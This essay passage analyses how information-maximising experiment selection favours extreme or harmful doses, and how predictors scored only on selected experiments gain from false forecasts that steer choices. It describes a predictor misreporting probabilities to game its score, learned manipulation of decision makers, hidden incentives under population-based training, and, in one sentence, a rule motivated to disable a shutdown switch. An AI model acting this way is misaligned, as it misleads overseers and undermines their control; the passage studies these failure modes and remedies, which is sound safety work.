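Here x is the dose, in multiples of the ordinary one, and a is the unknown strength. The predictor's uncertainty about a has the shape of a bell curve with a variance of 1. The noise, which covers random differences between mice, also has a variance of 1. The expected information gain from testing one mouse at dose x follows in four steps:

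1. Dividing the measured fall by x gives a + noise/x. The test therefore measures a with an error variance of 1/x², which shrinks as the dose rises.
2. For bell curves, the reciprocals of the variances add up. The reciprocal is 1 before the test and the test contributes x², so the variance of a afterwards is 1/(1 + x²).
3. The entropy of a bell curve with variance v is ½ ln(2πev), in nats.
4. Subtracting the entropy after the test from the entropy before it leaves a gain of ½ ln(1 + x²).

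| Dose | Expected information gain | Typical error in a afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 nats | 1 |
| 1 | 0.35 nats | 0.71 |
| 3 | 1.15 nats | 0.32 |
| 10 | 2.31 nats | 0.10 |
| 100 | 4.61 nats | 0.01 |

The gain has no maximum and the formula has no term for harm to the mouse, so the rule picks the largest dose in the candidate set, whether that is 10 or 1,000 times the ordinary dose.

The extreme experiment is not always the crueller one. Testing one mouse at dose 10 gives as much information as testing 100 mice at the ordinary dose. People might reasonably prefer either experiment, but the rule compares them only by the information they give.

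The result also depends on the assumption that the effect stays proportional at any dose, which isn't true of any real drug. If the effect instead levels off, so that the fall is a × x/(1 + x) plus noise, the gain never exceeds 0.35 nats, and dose 10 already provides 0.30. The largest dose is still the most informative, but by so little that almost any other consideration could outweigh the difference.

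### The two ends of a straight line

Most dose-response lines have an unknown starting level as well as an unknown slope. When a line is drawn through two dots, each dot may be a millimetre too high or too low. If the dots are 1 centimetre apart, errors in opposite directions change the slope by 0.2. If they are 20 centimetres apart, the same errors change it by only 0.01. Placing the dots as far apart as the paper allows therefore gives the most reliable slope.

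Statisticians have proved this in general. *Designs for Generalized Linear Models* (Atkinson and Woods, 2015) gives the standard result that the best design for fitting a straight line puts half of the trials at each end of the range. An experimenter who spread the trials evenly would need about three times as many to measure the slope equally well. In *Optimum Allocation in Linear Regression Theory*, Elfving considered a model with two unknown quantities and many possible kinds of observation. He found that estimating a single quantity takes only two of those kinds, and estimating both takes two or three.

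The extreme design is also good for prediction. In *The Equivalence of Two Extremum Problems*, Kiefer and Wolfowitz proved that the design with the best joint precision for a model's unknown quantities also minimises the largest prediction variance across the range. For a straight line, predictions are worst at the ends of the range. Putting half the trials at each end halves the variance there, compared with spreading the trials evenly.

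Estimating a curve requires some trials between the extremes. In *Optimum Designs in Regression Problems*, Kiefer and Wolfowitz (1959) worked out the best way to estimate the cubic term of a curve over a range from −1 to 1. Their design puts one sixth of the trials at each end and one third at each of the points −½ and ½, so two thirds of the trials are inside the range. Equally spaced trials would need over 38% more observations for the same precision.

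Trials at only the two ends cannot reveal that the line is really a curve. If the drug reached its full effect at half the maximum dose, testing mice only at zero and at the maximum would not show this. In *Information-based objective functions for active data selection* (1992), MacKay warned that all three of his criteria for choosing data assume that the set of hypotheses is correct, and that this might prove to be their main weakness. The weakness is more serious at extreme doses, because researchers usually have the least evidence there that their model holds.

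### Searches that start in the corners

Bayesian optimisation shows the same attraction to extremes. It usually relies on a Gaussian process, a model that predicts the result at an untested setting from the results at nearby ones and becomes less certain with distance. Bånkestad, Jarl and Sjölund (2026), in *Boundary Variance Inflation Causes Acquisition Bias in Gaussian Processes*, write the expected information gain from one test as

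½ ln(1 + s²/σ²)

where s² is the model's variance for the setting and σ² is the noise. The dose formula is the special case in which s² = x² and σ² = 1.

In a Gaussian process, the variance s² is large near the edges because a setting there has tested neighbours on only one side, and a corner has even fewer. Bånkestad and colleagues generated 10,000 random sets of tests with two adjustable variables and recorded which setting had the highest variance in each. These settings were concentrated at the corners. In further simulations with 1,000 random sets of 50 tests and up to six variables, the highest variance still tended to be at the boundary. The test results had no influence on this, because the variance depends only on which settings were tested, as long as the model's parameters stay fixed.

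When the rule instead scored each test by how much it would improve predictions across the whole range, it picked settings away from the boundary. This way of scoring helps when distant settings reveal little about each other. It would not help with the proportional drug, because the same number a determines the effect at every dose, so testing the largest dose is also the best way to learn about the ordinary dose.

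Rules for finding good results can also lead to extreme settings. *We Still Don't Understand High-Dimensional Bayesian Optimization* (2025) proves that with a linear model, any acquisition function that rises with both the predicted result and the uncertainty, such as expected improvement or the upper confidence bound, has its maximum on the boundary. This is because moving a promising setting further from the centre raises both, so no setting inside the range can be the best.

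*Correcting boundary over-exploration deficiencies in Bayesian optimization with virtual derivative sign observations* (Siivola, Vehtari and colleagues, 2017) tests a remedy for cases where people know that the best setting is not at the edge. When the next proposed test is within 1% of the edge, the program skips it, adds an artificial observation to the model that results get worse towards the edge, and chooses again. On 100 random functions of three variables, the remedy performed at least as well as the standard method, and its results varied less between runs. It also did better on 14 functions from a public benchmark. When the researchers put the best setting exactly on the edge, the remedy did slightly worse, as expected, because its assumption was false.

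An accurate model does not remove the problem. In *How Many Initial Points Does Bayesian Optimization Need?*, Cheon, Odgers and colleagues (2026) gave the search the exact statistical model they had drawn the function from. The search covered a grid of 1,331 points, starting with some random tests and then using expected improvement to choose the rest. They counted all the tests needed to find the best point and averaged over 100,000 runs for each number of random tests.

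| Random tests at the start | Average total number of tests |
|---|---|
| 1 | 94 |
| 16 | 76.4 |
| 35 | 81 |

When the search started with a single random test, it tended to test the corners furthest from that point first, although the best point was well inside the grid. Starting with 16 random tests reduced the uncertainty everywhere and made many of these corner tests unnecessary, while 35 were more than the search needed.

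Cheon and colleagues also tried Thompson sampling, which draws one plausible function at random and tests the point where that function is highest. Its performance barely depended on the number of random tests, but it was worse overall in their experiments. Looking two steps ahead also reduced the problem, because the rule then partly accounts for the later drawbacks of testing in a corner. Planning ahead therefore wastes fewer tests here, although it also gave the rule in the shutdown example an incentive to disable the switch.

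### Choosing how hard to intervene

Picking the corners of a mathematical grid is harmless, but an extreme choice could do harm when the rule decides how strongly to interfere with a living system. Tigas, Annadani and colleagues (2022), in *Interventions, Where and How?*, built a method that picks both the variable to change and the value to give it, based on the expected information gain about a network of causes and effects. Earlier methods of this kind mostly picked only the variable and set it to an arbitrary value such as 0.

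The researchers tested the method on simulated networks of 50 variables with curved relationships, in 100 runs with different random seeds. Choosing the value by information gain recovered the network better than always using 0, while drawing values from the ordinary data did worse than using 0. They suggest that the model's uncertainty is already fairly low for the values that occur most often, so repeating them adds little information.

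This is evidence that the most informative values tend to be unusual, not that they tend to be the largest, because when relationships are curved, the most informative value can lie inside the range. People chose k, and the program could only search between −k and k. Tigas and colleagues give a permitted range of dosages as an example of such a limit. For a simulated gene network, they used only knockouts, which switch a gene off completely. A knockout is about as extreme as an intervention on a gene can be, and people chose it in advance.

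### When extreme doses tell little

Many experiments record only whether something happened, for example whether a mouse's blood pressure fell below a certain level. Researchers often describe the chance of this with a logistic curve:

P(response) = 1/(1 + e^−(b + cx))

The curve is S-shaped. It starts near 0, rises most steeply where half the mice respond, and flattens near 1. The two unknown quantities, b and c, determine where it rises and how steeply.

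A very high dose is nearly useless for measuring this curve, because almost every mouse responds whatever the exact values of b and c. The information from one mouse's result is proportional to P(1 − P), which is 0.25 at a response rate of 50% but only about 0.01 at 99%. Testing every mouse at the 50% dose would locate the middle of the curve but would not measure its steepness. The best design gives up some information per mouse so that it can measure both.

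Suppose half of the mice get a dose at distance d above the middle and half get one at distance d below it, in units that make c equal to 1. Their joint precision for b and c is then proportional to d × P(1 − P), which gives these efficiencies:

| Distance d from the middle | Response rates | Efficiency |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 38% and 62% | 52% |
| 1 | 27% and 73% | 88% |
| 1.54 | 18% and 82% | 100% |
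| 3 | 5% and 95% | 61% |
| 5 | 0.7% and 99.3% | 15% |
| 10 | 0.005% and 99.995% | 0.2% |

An efficiency of 50% means the design needs twice as many mice for the same precision. Atkinson and Woods place the exact optimum at response rates of 17.6% and 82.4%. *The Statistical Compass* (2026) sums up the advice as "bracket the steep part of the curve".

In the proportional model, a higher dose spreads the predictions further apart while the noise stays the same. But in the logistic model, all plausible curves predict the same result at high enough doses, so testing those doses can't help distinguish between them.

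The logistic curve offers limited protection, because the best doses depend on its steepness, which researchers do not know beforehand. The weaker the effect they expect, the more extreme the doses that seem best. Atkinson and Woods calculate that a design made for a steepness of 0.5 has an efficiency of 5.72% if the true steepness is 2. A laboratory using that design would need about 17 times as many mice as necessary, and would test nearly all of them at doses where the outcome was never in doubt.

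Adding a second drug can make extreme doses score well again. Suppose one drug lowers blood pressure, the other raises it, and the model assumes that equal doses cancel out. If a mouse gets 100 units of each, its predicted chance of a response is still 50%, and the experiment scores well because the result is uncertain. Atkinson and Woods note that with more than one variable, people have to limit the range of settings again.

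Other response curves also favour the maximum. For a curve that rises with the logarithm of the dose, *Bayesian optimal designs for dose-response curves with common parameters* (2017) derives designs that include the highest permitted dose. One of them divides a treatment group equally between zero, an intermediate dose and the maximum. People may also add extremes that don't come from the formula. For example, in a toxicology study on sea urchins, *Failure of Optimal Design Theory?* (2025) assigns a fixed share of the trials to a dose of 10,000 to make sure that all the animals at that dose die.

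### Putting a price on the dose

The simplest remedy is to subtract a cost from the information gain. With a cost of k nats per unit of dose, the rule maximises

½ ln(1 + x²) − kx

Information increases with the dose x at a rate of x/(1 + x²), so the rule raises the dose until this rate falls to k. The best dose is x = (1 + √(1 − 4k²))/(2k), if the information gained at that dose exceeds its cost.

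| Cost per unit of dose | Dose the rule picks |
|---|---|
| 0.001 nats | about 1,000 |
| 0.1 nats | 9.9 |
| 0.3 nats | 3 |
| 0.4 nats | 2 |
| 0.41 nats | 0 |

A cost stops the dose from growing without limit, but a small cost still leaves it very high. If people count only the price of the drug, the rule may still choose hundreds of times the ordinary dose. At the high-cost end of the table, the choice jumps from 2 straight to 0, because no dose is then worth its cost. A rule that divides the gain by the cost would always pick a dose of about 2, whatever the drug's price.

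The form of the penalty for harm also matters, because harm often rises faster than the dose. Penalties of 0.01x² and 0.1x are equal at dose 10, but the rule picks a dose of 7 under the first and 9.9 under the second. If the drug's effect levels off as x/(1 + x), a penalty of 0.1 per unit brings the dose down to 1. People therefore have to decide how many nats a mouse's suffering is worth, and even then the chosen dose depends on the shape of the dose-response curve, which the experiment is supposed to measure.

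### Choices that sit at the harm limit

A guardrail limits risk instead of penalizing it. Suppose each unit of dose adds 0.1 percentage points to the chance of serious harm, and the guardrail blocks any experiment with an estimated chance above 1%. Since information gain rises with the dose, the rule always picks dose 10, the highest that passes. A limit meant as an emergency stop may therefore become the usual level of risk.

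Errors in the estimates make this worse. Suppose the predictor's estimate of harm is equally likely to be half or double the true value. If it is double, the guardrail allows only dose 5. If it is half, the guardrail allows dose 20, where the true chance of harm is 2%. With one drug, the experiment exceeds the intended limit half the time.

Suppose the rule can choose among ten equally informative drugs with independent errors. It picks the drug that the guardrail allows at the highest dose, which will be a drug whose harm the predictor has underestimated, if there is one. The chance of at least one such drug is 1,023 in 1,024. The selected experiment therefore almost always carries twice the permitted risk, even though the predictor overestimates harm as often as it underestimates it. Adding more drugs makes this outcome even more likely.

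If people know how large the errors can be, they can lower the limit to allow for them. If the predictor's estimates of harm may be half the true value, a limit of 0.5% keeps the true chance of harm at or below 1%. This lowers the highest dose that can pass from 20 to 10, which reduces the information gained by about 0.7 nats. The 0.5% limit is still too high if the predictor sometimes underestimates harm by a factor of ten.

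Bengio and colleagues proposed a related precaution in 2025 for cases where the definition of harm is unclear. Their guardrail would estimate the chance that an action violates at least one of a range of plausible interpretations of the safety rules. They were concerned that a system pursuing a demanding goal might find a loophole in a single interpretation. The guardrail would therefore reject an experiment that counts as harmless only under the most lenient interpretation.

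Requiring confidence that an experiment is safe also counters the tendency to choose extreme ones. Bånkestad and colleagues point out that high uncertainty near the boundary can make those settings harder to certify as safe. If the safety check uses a cautious upper estimate of harm and not just the average, the uncertainty that raises an experiment's information score also makes it harder for the experiment to pass.

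The 2025 plan uses a generator that draws experiments at random, favouring the more informative ones, instead of always taking the top-scoring one. This weakens the preference for doses at the edge of the range but does not establish which range is safe. If the chance of each dose between 0 and 10 is proportional to its information gain, the average dose is 6.3 instead of 10. But if the range extends to 1,000, the average is about 540.

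### Whether the predictor needs a goal

None of these results requires the predictor to have a goal. In the dose example, it supplies only its uncertainty about a and the size of the noise, and neither number depends on what the rule is for. High doses score well because of the criterion, the assumed response curve and the range of candidates, all of which people can inspect. The combined system does have a goal in a thin sense, which is to resolve a question, and a drastic experiment is a means to that goal.

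The harm limit depends on the predictor's accuracy, not its goals. Unintentional errors are enough to make the selected experiments more dangerous than estimated. A predictor with the goal of raising doses could produce the same pattern by deliberately lowering its harm estimates, so the pattern alone is not evidence of a hidden goal.

An observer also cannot tell from the doses in the proportional example whether a rule maximizes information or harm, since both kinds of rule would pick the highest dose. The observer can tell with the logistic curve, because a rule that maximizes information picks doses near those at which 18% and 82% of the mice respond, while a rule that maximizes harm still picks the highest dose available.

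## When a predictor is scored only on the experiment its forecast selected

The rule picked drastic doses even though the predictor's probabilities were as accurate as the data allowed. Some training methods can also make the probabilities themselves inaccurate. A laboratory can check a forecast only for the experiment it runs. If the forecasts determine which experiment it runs, a false forecast can score better than an honest one by leading the laboratory to choose an experiment whose result is easier to predict.

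This can happen even if the forecast has no effect on any result. The mice respond to the drug in the same way whatever the predictor forecasts. *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (2023) instead analyses self-fulfilling forecasts, which affect the outcomes they predict.

### A false forecast that pays

Suppose three theories of the blood pressure drug remain, and each predicts every result with certainty. Given the data, the correct probabilities are 0.5 for the heart theory, 0.4 for the vessel theory and 0.1 for the kidney theory, in which the drug works by making the kidneys excrete salt. The candidate set contains two experiments. In the pacemaker trial, the pressure still falls if the vessel theory or the kidney theory is true, so a fall has a probability of 0.5. The urine test finds a normal amount of salt unless the kidney theory is true, so a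 normal result has a probability of 0.9.

Each theory predicts definite results, so anyone who knew the true theory could predict both experiments perfectly. The expected information gain of each experiment therefore equals the uncertainty about its result, and the rule selects the experiment with the most uncertain forecast. With honest forecasts, this is the pacemaker trial, which has an expected gain of 1 bit, compared with 0.47 bits for the urine test.

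The training program then gives the predictor a log score, which is the natural logarithm of the probability it gave to the actual result. If the experiment is fixed in advance, an honest forecast has the best expected score, which is ln 0.5 = −0.69 for the pacemaker trial.

Now suppose the predictor returns 0.95 for the pacemaker trial and still 0.9 for the urine test. The pacemaker trial now seems less informative, so the rule selects the urine test. The predictor's expected score is 0.9 × ln 0.9 + 0.1 × ln 0.1 = −0.33, which is better than −0.69. The false forecast does not lower its score, because the laboratory never runs the pacemaker trial.

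A consistency check would not expose the false forecast. If the predictor gave 0.05 to the heart theory, 0.85 to the vessel theory and 0.10 to the kidney theory, these numbers would imply exactly 0.95 and 0.9 for the two experiments. After a normal urine test, the laboratory would put the vessel theory at 0.94, although the data support only 0.44. It would have gained less than half the information it could have, and would be confident in a theory that is probably false.

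The conflict does not depend on these numbers. The expected log score of an honest forecast is minus the entropy of the result, so when the theories predict definite results, the score ranks the experiments in exactly the opposite order to the rule. The conflict is weaker when the theories give only probabilities. In the original A/B example, all three experiments had a 50% chance of a positive result, so the predictor's expected score was −0.69 whichever one the laboratory ran, and changing the choice would not have raised it.

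Adjusting the score for an experiment's difficulty does not solve the problem. Suppose the program adds the entropy of the forecast to the score, so that an honest forecast has an expected total of 0 for either experiment. The predictor can then raise its expected total by overstating its uncertainty. Suppose it returns 0.71 instead of 0.9 for the urine test, and 0.95 for the pacemaker trial so that the rule still picks the urine test. Its expected total is then 0.17.

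### Experts who advise on a decision

Economists and computer scientists first studied this problem with human experts in mind. Othman and Sandholm described it in 2010, using an example that Hudson (2024) retells in *Joint Scoring Rules*. A decision maker wants success and can choose between two options, one with a 50% chance of success and one with a 25% chance. An honest expert leads the decision maker to choose the first option and expects a log score of −0.69. An expert who claims the first option has only a 20% chance leads the decision maker to choose the second, whose outcome is easier to predict, and expects a score of −0.56.

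Othman and Sandholm proved that this problem has no general solution if the decision maker always takes the option with the best forecast and the scoring rule is symmetric, meaning that it treats all outcomes alike. In their setting, though, whether honesty conflicts with a good score depends partly on the options' chances of success. If the better option had a 90% chance of success, it would also be the easier one to predict, and the expert could not score better by lying. A laboratory that looks for uncertain results does not avoid the conflict this way, because the experiments it prefers are the harder ones to predict.

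Paying experts for improving on an earlier forecast creates a different temptation. *Decision Markets With Good Incentives* (Chen, Kash and colleagues, 2011) describes a manager choosing between two software developers. Current forecasts give developer A a 60% chance of finishing a project on time and developer B an 80% chance. An expert believes the chances are 70% and 80%. If she reports this honestly, the manager hires B and she earns nothing, because she agrees with the current forecast for B. If she instead claims that B is incompetent, the manager hires A, and she can be paid for improving A's forecast. Similarly, a laboratory that scored a new predictor by its improvement over an old one would reward it for steering the laboratory toward experiments that the old predictor forecast worst, whether or not they were informative.

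### Giving every experiment a chance

Chen and colleagues showed how to restore the predictor's incentive to be honest. The decision maker gives every option some chance of being chosen, then divides the score by the chance the chosen option had. *Eliciting Predictions and Recommendations for Decision Making* (Chen, Kash and colleagues, 2014) compares this to a teaching assistant who can mark only one question on each exam. If students know which questions the assistant is likely to mark, they neglect the others. If the assistant might mark any question, and gives extra weight to the unlikely ones, each student's expected grade is the same as if the assistant had marked them all.

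Suppose the laboratory runs the top-ranked experiment with a chance of 0.9 and the other with a chance of 0.1. For honest forecasts, the expected weighted score is

0.9 × (−0.69/0.9) + 0.1 × (−0.33/0.1) = −0.69 − 0.33 = −1.02

The chances cancel, so the predictor gains nothing by changing them. It can improve its expected score only by making its forecasts more accurate. A forecast of 0.95 for the pacemaker trial has an expected score of ½ ln 0.95 + ½ ln 0.05 = −1.52, which lowers the total to −1.85.

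| How the laboratory chooses and scores | Expected score if honest | Expected score if the predictor returns 0.95 for the pacemaker trial |
|---|---|---|
| Always runs the top-ranked experiment | −0.69 | −0.33 |
| Chances of 0.9 and 0.1, ordinary score | −0.66 | −0.44 |
| Chances of 0.9 and 0.1, score divided by the chance | −1.02 | −1.85 |

In the middle row, random selection adds some risk to the false forecast, but the false forecast still scores better on average than an honest one. Weighting the scores as well removes that advantage.

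According to the 2014 paper, a decision maker such as the laboratory can set the chances after seeing the forecasts, as long as every option keeps some chance of being chosen and the weights match those chances. *Decision Market Based Learning For Multi-agent Contextual Bandit Problems* (2022) uses the same weighting to train software agents instead of paying people.

One drawback of the weighted score is noise. An honest predictor scores −0.77 in 90% of rounds and −1.05 in another 9%. In the remaining 1%, the laboratory runs the urine test and gets the unlikely result, and the score is −23. Measuring the predictor's average score to a given precision takes about 11 times as many rounds as it would if the laboratory ran both experiments every time. Lowering the chance of the urine test to 1% would make the rare bad score −230. In the setting with human experts, Chen and colleagues proved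 that the decision maker's possible loss has no upper limit as the chance of any option approaches zero. Hudson makes the corresponding point for AI, that smaller chances require more training data.

The other drawback is that the laboratory must sometimes run an experiment it expects to be poor. With two harmless candidates, this lowers the average information gain only from 1 bit to 0.95. With 1,001 candidates, a laboratory that reserved 10% of its rounds for the 1,000 lower-ranked ones would run each of them once in 10,000 rounds, or about once in 385 years if an experiment takes two weeks.

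Some candidate experiments may also be dangerous. Chen and colleagues proved that, in general, every option must have some chance of being chosen, because experts have no incentive to be accurate about options that nobody will test. This is a problem for the guardrail, which relies on the predictor's estimates of harm. A predictor trained for a good score could get a hard-to-predict experiment rejected by overstating its harm, and the laboratory would never find out. People can avoid this by removing dangerous experiments from the candidate set before the predictor makes any forecasts. Only the remaining experiments then need a chance of being chosen.

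A simpler version scores the predictor on only some of the rounds. *Good and safe uses of AI Oracles* (2017) proposes training a question-answering AI only on occasions when nobody sees its answer. The laboratory could likewise ignore the forecasts in one round out of ten, toss a coin to choose between the two experiments, and train the predictor only on the results of those rounds. The results need no weights, because the coin gives both experiments the same chance. But the predictor would learn nothing from the other nine rounds.

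### Solutions without random choices

*Beyond Self-Resolution* (2026) treats random selection as one of several ways to keep the result used for scoring independent of the advice. Another is to score the predictor on something people can observe whatever they decide. *Proxy Forecasting to Avoid Stochastic Decision Rules in Decision Markets* (2023) develops this idea so that decision makers don't have to choose options they expect to be worse. In the blood pressure laboratory, the predictor might forecast a quick cell test related to each experiment. The laboratory would run all the cell tests, but only the most informative experiment on mice. The predictor would then have a reason to be honest about the cells, but this helps with the mice only if the cell and mouse results are closely related.

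The laboratory could instead ask for a recommendation. Chen and colleagues show that this works for a company that wants to maximise profit, because it can offer the expert a share. But their finding rules out a similar payment for a laboratory that prefers uncertain results, if the payment depends only on the forecast and the result. Suppose an experiment is equally likely to come out positive or negative. An expert who recommends it can expect at most the average of the highest payment for a positive result and the highest payment for a negative one. The expert would do at least as well by recommending an experiment that is certain to produce whichever result has the higher maximum payment, and the laboratory would learn nothing from that experiment.

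Oesterheld and Conitzer's *Decision Scoring Rules* studies experts who both recommend an option and predict its outcome. In one example, the expert is paid the Brier score, which is based on squared errors and has a maximum of 1. If the best option is equally likely to lead to any of four outcomes, an honest expert who recommends it expects 0.25, but could get 1 by recommending a bad option whose outcome is certain. They prove that a payment that always rewards the best recommendation can also reward accuracy about that option's expected value, but not about any other feature of its outcomes. Their solution is to give or sell the expert shares in the project.

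For a predictor, the share might be a reward based on how much knowledge the experiment produced. Someone would have to measure that knowledge without relying on the predictor's probabilities, because the predictor could distort them to increase its reward. Even if the measurement worked, the reward would give the predictor a stake in what happens in the laboratory, which the Scientist AI is meant not to have.

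Hudson proposes making several predictors compete by scoring each on its own accuracy minus the average accuracy of the others. An easier experiment raises all their accuracies equally, so it improves none of their scores. The decision maker also uses the most favourable forecast for each option, which for a laboratory seeking information is the most uncertain one.

Suppose two predictors both return 0.95 for the pacemaker trial. The rule runs the urine test, and both score 0. If one of them switches to the honest 0.5, the rule runs the pacemaker trial, and the honest predictor expects a score of −0.69 + 1.52 = 0.83, so hiding the trial is not stable. Hudson's proof assumes that all the predictors know the true probabilities, which no laboratory can guarantee. The proof also does not cover laboratories that average the forecasts. For example, forecasts of 0.05 and 0.95 average to 0.5, which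 would make the experiment look highly uncertain even though both predictors are confident.

### Which training methods create the incentive

The temptation to give a false forecast exists only if training responds to the choice of experiment. For two experiments, the predictor's expected score is

chance of the pacemaker trial × expected score there + chance of the urine test × expected score there

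Training can raise this sum by making the forecasts more accurate or by shifting the chances towards the easier experiment. Ordinary supervised learning only makes the forecasts more accurate. After the laboratory runs an experiment, the training program adjusts the predictor to give the observed result a higher probability. The program calculates this adjustment after the rule has chosen the experiment, and it treats that choice as fixed. *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (2019) describes a supervised system as one that acts as if its answer did not affect the correct label, even when it does.

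In the example, positive and negative results of the pacemaker trial are equally common, and training on each result pulls the forecast towards it. At 0.5, the two results pull equally hard in opposite directions, so the forecast stays there on average. At 0.95, a negative result pulls 19 times as hard as a positive one, so training would bring the forecast back down. This correction happens only if the laboratory runs the trial. If a supervised predictor starts with a mistaken forecast of 0.95, training does not reward the mistake, but the rule may prevent the laboratory from collecting the data that would fix it.

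Reinforcement learning, by contrast, treats the forecast as an action and the score as a reward, and makes forecasts that led to high rewards more likely. Since 0.95 scores −0.33 on average and 0.5 scores −0.69, it favours the false forecast once it has tried both. It may not try both, because small departures from honesty lower the score. A forecast of 0.6 still leads to the pacemaker trial and scores −0.71, and 0.89 scores −1.16. The rule switches to the urine test only above 0.9. A predictor that begins at 0.5 and varies its forecasts only slightly may therefore remain honest. If it begins at 0.92, training discourages it from moving down to 0.89, which would lower its average score by about 0.83.

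Hudson tested training of this kind in a small simulation with eight options and eight possible outcomes. The decision maker chose at random but was more likely to pick options with better forecasts, and the training calculation included the effect of each forecast on that choice. The model became very accurate about the options it steered the decision maker towards. Its accuracy across all eight options rose at first and then fell sharply, and the decision maker's benefit stopped increasing. When Hudson removed the effect on the choice from the calculation, a model that had already learned to manipulate the decision maker did so less. Competition between two different forecasts from the same model reduced the manipulation faster and further.

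Bengio and colleagues use a similar separation in their 2026 design, where no training signal may flow back through a released prediction to change the predictor. One way to implement this is a stop-gradient, which treats a number as fixed while calculating an update.

Supervised learning can still lead to the false forecast if people then choose among models by the same score. Suppose a laboratory trains 20 predictors and, by accident, one of them returns 0.95 for the pacemaker trial while the others are honest. The laboratory uses each predictor's forecasts to select an experiment, then keeps the predictor with the best average score. The honest ones average −0.69 and the mistaken one −0.33, so the laboratory keeps the mistaken one, even though no training step rewarded its error.

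Consequence-invariant training rules out choosing between saved versions of a predictor this way. Bengio and colleagues require developers to compare the versions on fixed data instead. If the laboratory had a fixed set of results from both experiments, the honest predictors would score −1.02 for each pair of results and the mistaken one would score −1.85, so the laboratory would reject the mistaken one.

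A rule for developers does not cover everyone who chooses between predictors. Hudson lists economic competition among the ways such an incentive could arise without deliberate training. If laboratories buy the predictor with the best record on the experiments they ran, they favour products that avoid difficult experiments, even if every supplier trains honestly. Hudson also warns that a model might learn to search internally for forecasts that will score well, so supervised training makes the false forecast less likely but does not rule it out.

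Reversing the rule, as in the earlier test, could reveal a hidden goal in a predictor trained by reinforcement learning. If the rule ran the experiment with the most certain forecast, the predictor would gain nothing by returning 0.95 for the pacemaker trial. It could return 0.95 under the original rule and 0.5 under the reversed one, from the same data about the drug. By Kenton and colleagues' definition, that predictor is an agent when its training is counted as part of it, and its goal, which nobody wrote into the rule or asked for, is to get predictable experiments run.

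## Retraining on data that earlier choices produced

When a laboratory runs a series of experiments, developers add each result to the dataset and train the next predictor on the larger dataset. The new predictor's forecasts then determine the next experiment. Each predictor therefore influences the data its successors learn from, even if every training run uses ordinary supervised learning.

This influence need not distort the conclusions. In the A/B example, a positive pacemaker trial raises the probability of theory A from 0.5 to 0.9 whether a rule or a coin toss picked the trial, because Bayes' rule uses only the chance of the result under each theory. But the laboratory must record every result, including the disappointing ones.

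Experiments that the rule never selects are a bigger problem. The rule tends to select experiments the predictor is too unsure about, and the results correct those forecasts, but it passes over experiments the predictor is too sure about, so those errors remain. After many rounds, the remaining errors are mostly overconfidence. In their 2026 paper, Bengio and colleagues assume that a growing dataset eventually contains all the information about causes that observable facts could provide. A rule that never returns to questions on which the predictor is wrongly certain can violate that assumption.

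### Forecasts that change their own outcomes

A performative forecast changes the outcome it predicts. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a bank that charges a loan applicant a high interest rate because it estimates that the applicant is likely to default. The high rate then makes default more likely.

They write D(θ) for the distribution of data that results when people act on a model with parameters θ. Retraining fits the next model to the data that the current one produced:

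next θ = the θ with the lowest average error on data from D(current θ)

A model is performatively stable if retraining returns the same model. It is performatively optimal if no other model would have a lower average error when each model is tested on the data it produces.

Perdomo and colleagues illustrate the difference with a biased coin, and the same arithmetic applies to a clinical trial. Suppose funders respond to published forecasts of whether the trial will finish. If the forecast is 0.5, the chance of finishing is 0.7, and each percentage point added to the forecast raises that chance by 0.25 percentage points. Developers start with a forecast of 0.5 and retrain after observing many similar trials.

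| Published forecast | Actual chance of finishing | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 (start) | 0.7 | 0.250 |
| 0.7 (after one retraining) | 0.75 | 0.190 |
| 0.75 (after two) | 0.7625 | 0.181 |
| 0.767 (stable point) | 0.767 | 0.179 |
| 0.9 (optimal) | 0.8 | 0.170 |

Each retraining closes three quarters of the remaining gap to the stable point, 0.767, where the forecast is accurate. A forecast of 0.9 has the lowest error, although the trial then has only an 80% chance of finishing. The exaggerated forecast attracts funding, which makes the outcome less uncertain, and this lowers the error by more than the exaggeration adds. Retraining never reaches 0.9 because each run treats its data as fixed. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner's survey *Performative Prediction* (2023) distinguishes learning from steering. In this example, moving from 0.5 to 0.767 is learning, and moving on to 0.9 would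 be steering.

Perdomo and colleagues proved that retraining converges to a stable model if the error function is smooth and strongly convex (curved like a bowl) and a small change in the model changes the data only slightly. If any of these conditions fails, retraining may never converge.

A stable forecast can also be wrong when the model determines which data people collect, as with the forecast of 0.95 that led the laboratory not to run the pacemaker trial.

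Retraining may have several stable points. Heitzig (2026), in *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles via Lattice Theory*, imagines a founder who asks how likely her startup is to succeed, knowing that investors will read the answer. Announcing 0.1, 0.8 or 0.9 would make that forecast correct, but 0.8 is unstable. If retraining began slightly below 0.8, the forecasts would fall towards 0.1, and if it began slightly above, they would rise towards 0.9. A small error in the first round could therefore decide whether the company succeeds.

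The people in a study may also react to predictions differently from everyone else. In *Performative Learning Theory* (2026), Rodemann, Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues describe a worst case in which the sample misleadingly makes the predictions come true while the wider population makes them false. For example, volunteers who hear that a drug is promising might take every dose, while later patients who hear the same thing might stop watching their diet. The study's data would then confirm a forecast that fails in ordinary use. The paper finds a basic trade-off between changing the world through predictions and learning from the world.

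### When selection reveals a hidden incentive

Ordinary retraining learns from data without steering what data comes next, but adding another layer of selection can change that. In *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) studied learners that could improve their performance by changing their own future data. They call the incentive to do this hidden if the learner behaves as though it did not exist. They built two very simple tests to see which training methods keep it hidden.

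In the first test, a learner predicts two random numbers in each round. Both average zero, so the most accurate prediction is zero for both. However, if the learner predicts more than 0.5 for one of them, the other will be exactly zero in the next round. If both numbers have a variance of 1, predicting zero for both gives an average total squared error of 2 per round. Always predicting just over 0.5 for that one number and zero for the other lowers this to about 1.25.

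The second test is a prisoner's dilemma in which the learner plays against its own previous move. The rewards are:

| Previous move | Reward for defecting now | Reward for cooperating now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected | −½ | −1 |
| Cooperated | ½ | 0 |

Defecting always earns half a point more than cooperating in the current round but reduces the next round's reward by a full point. Krueger and colleagues trained the learner to maximise only its current reward, so it should learn to defect. A learner that mostly cooperates fails the test because it is giving up current reward to increase its future reward.

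The standard versions of both learners passed. The researchers then added population-based training, which trains many learners side by side. At set intervals, it replaces the worst 20% with copies of the best 20% and randomly adjusts settings such as the learning rate. With large populations, the learners often failed both tests, although the formulas for error and reward had not changed. Shorter intervals also made failure more common.

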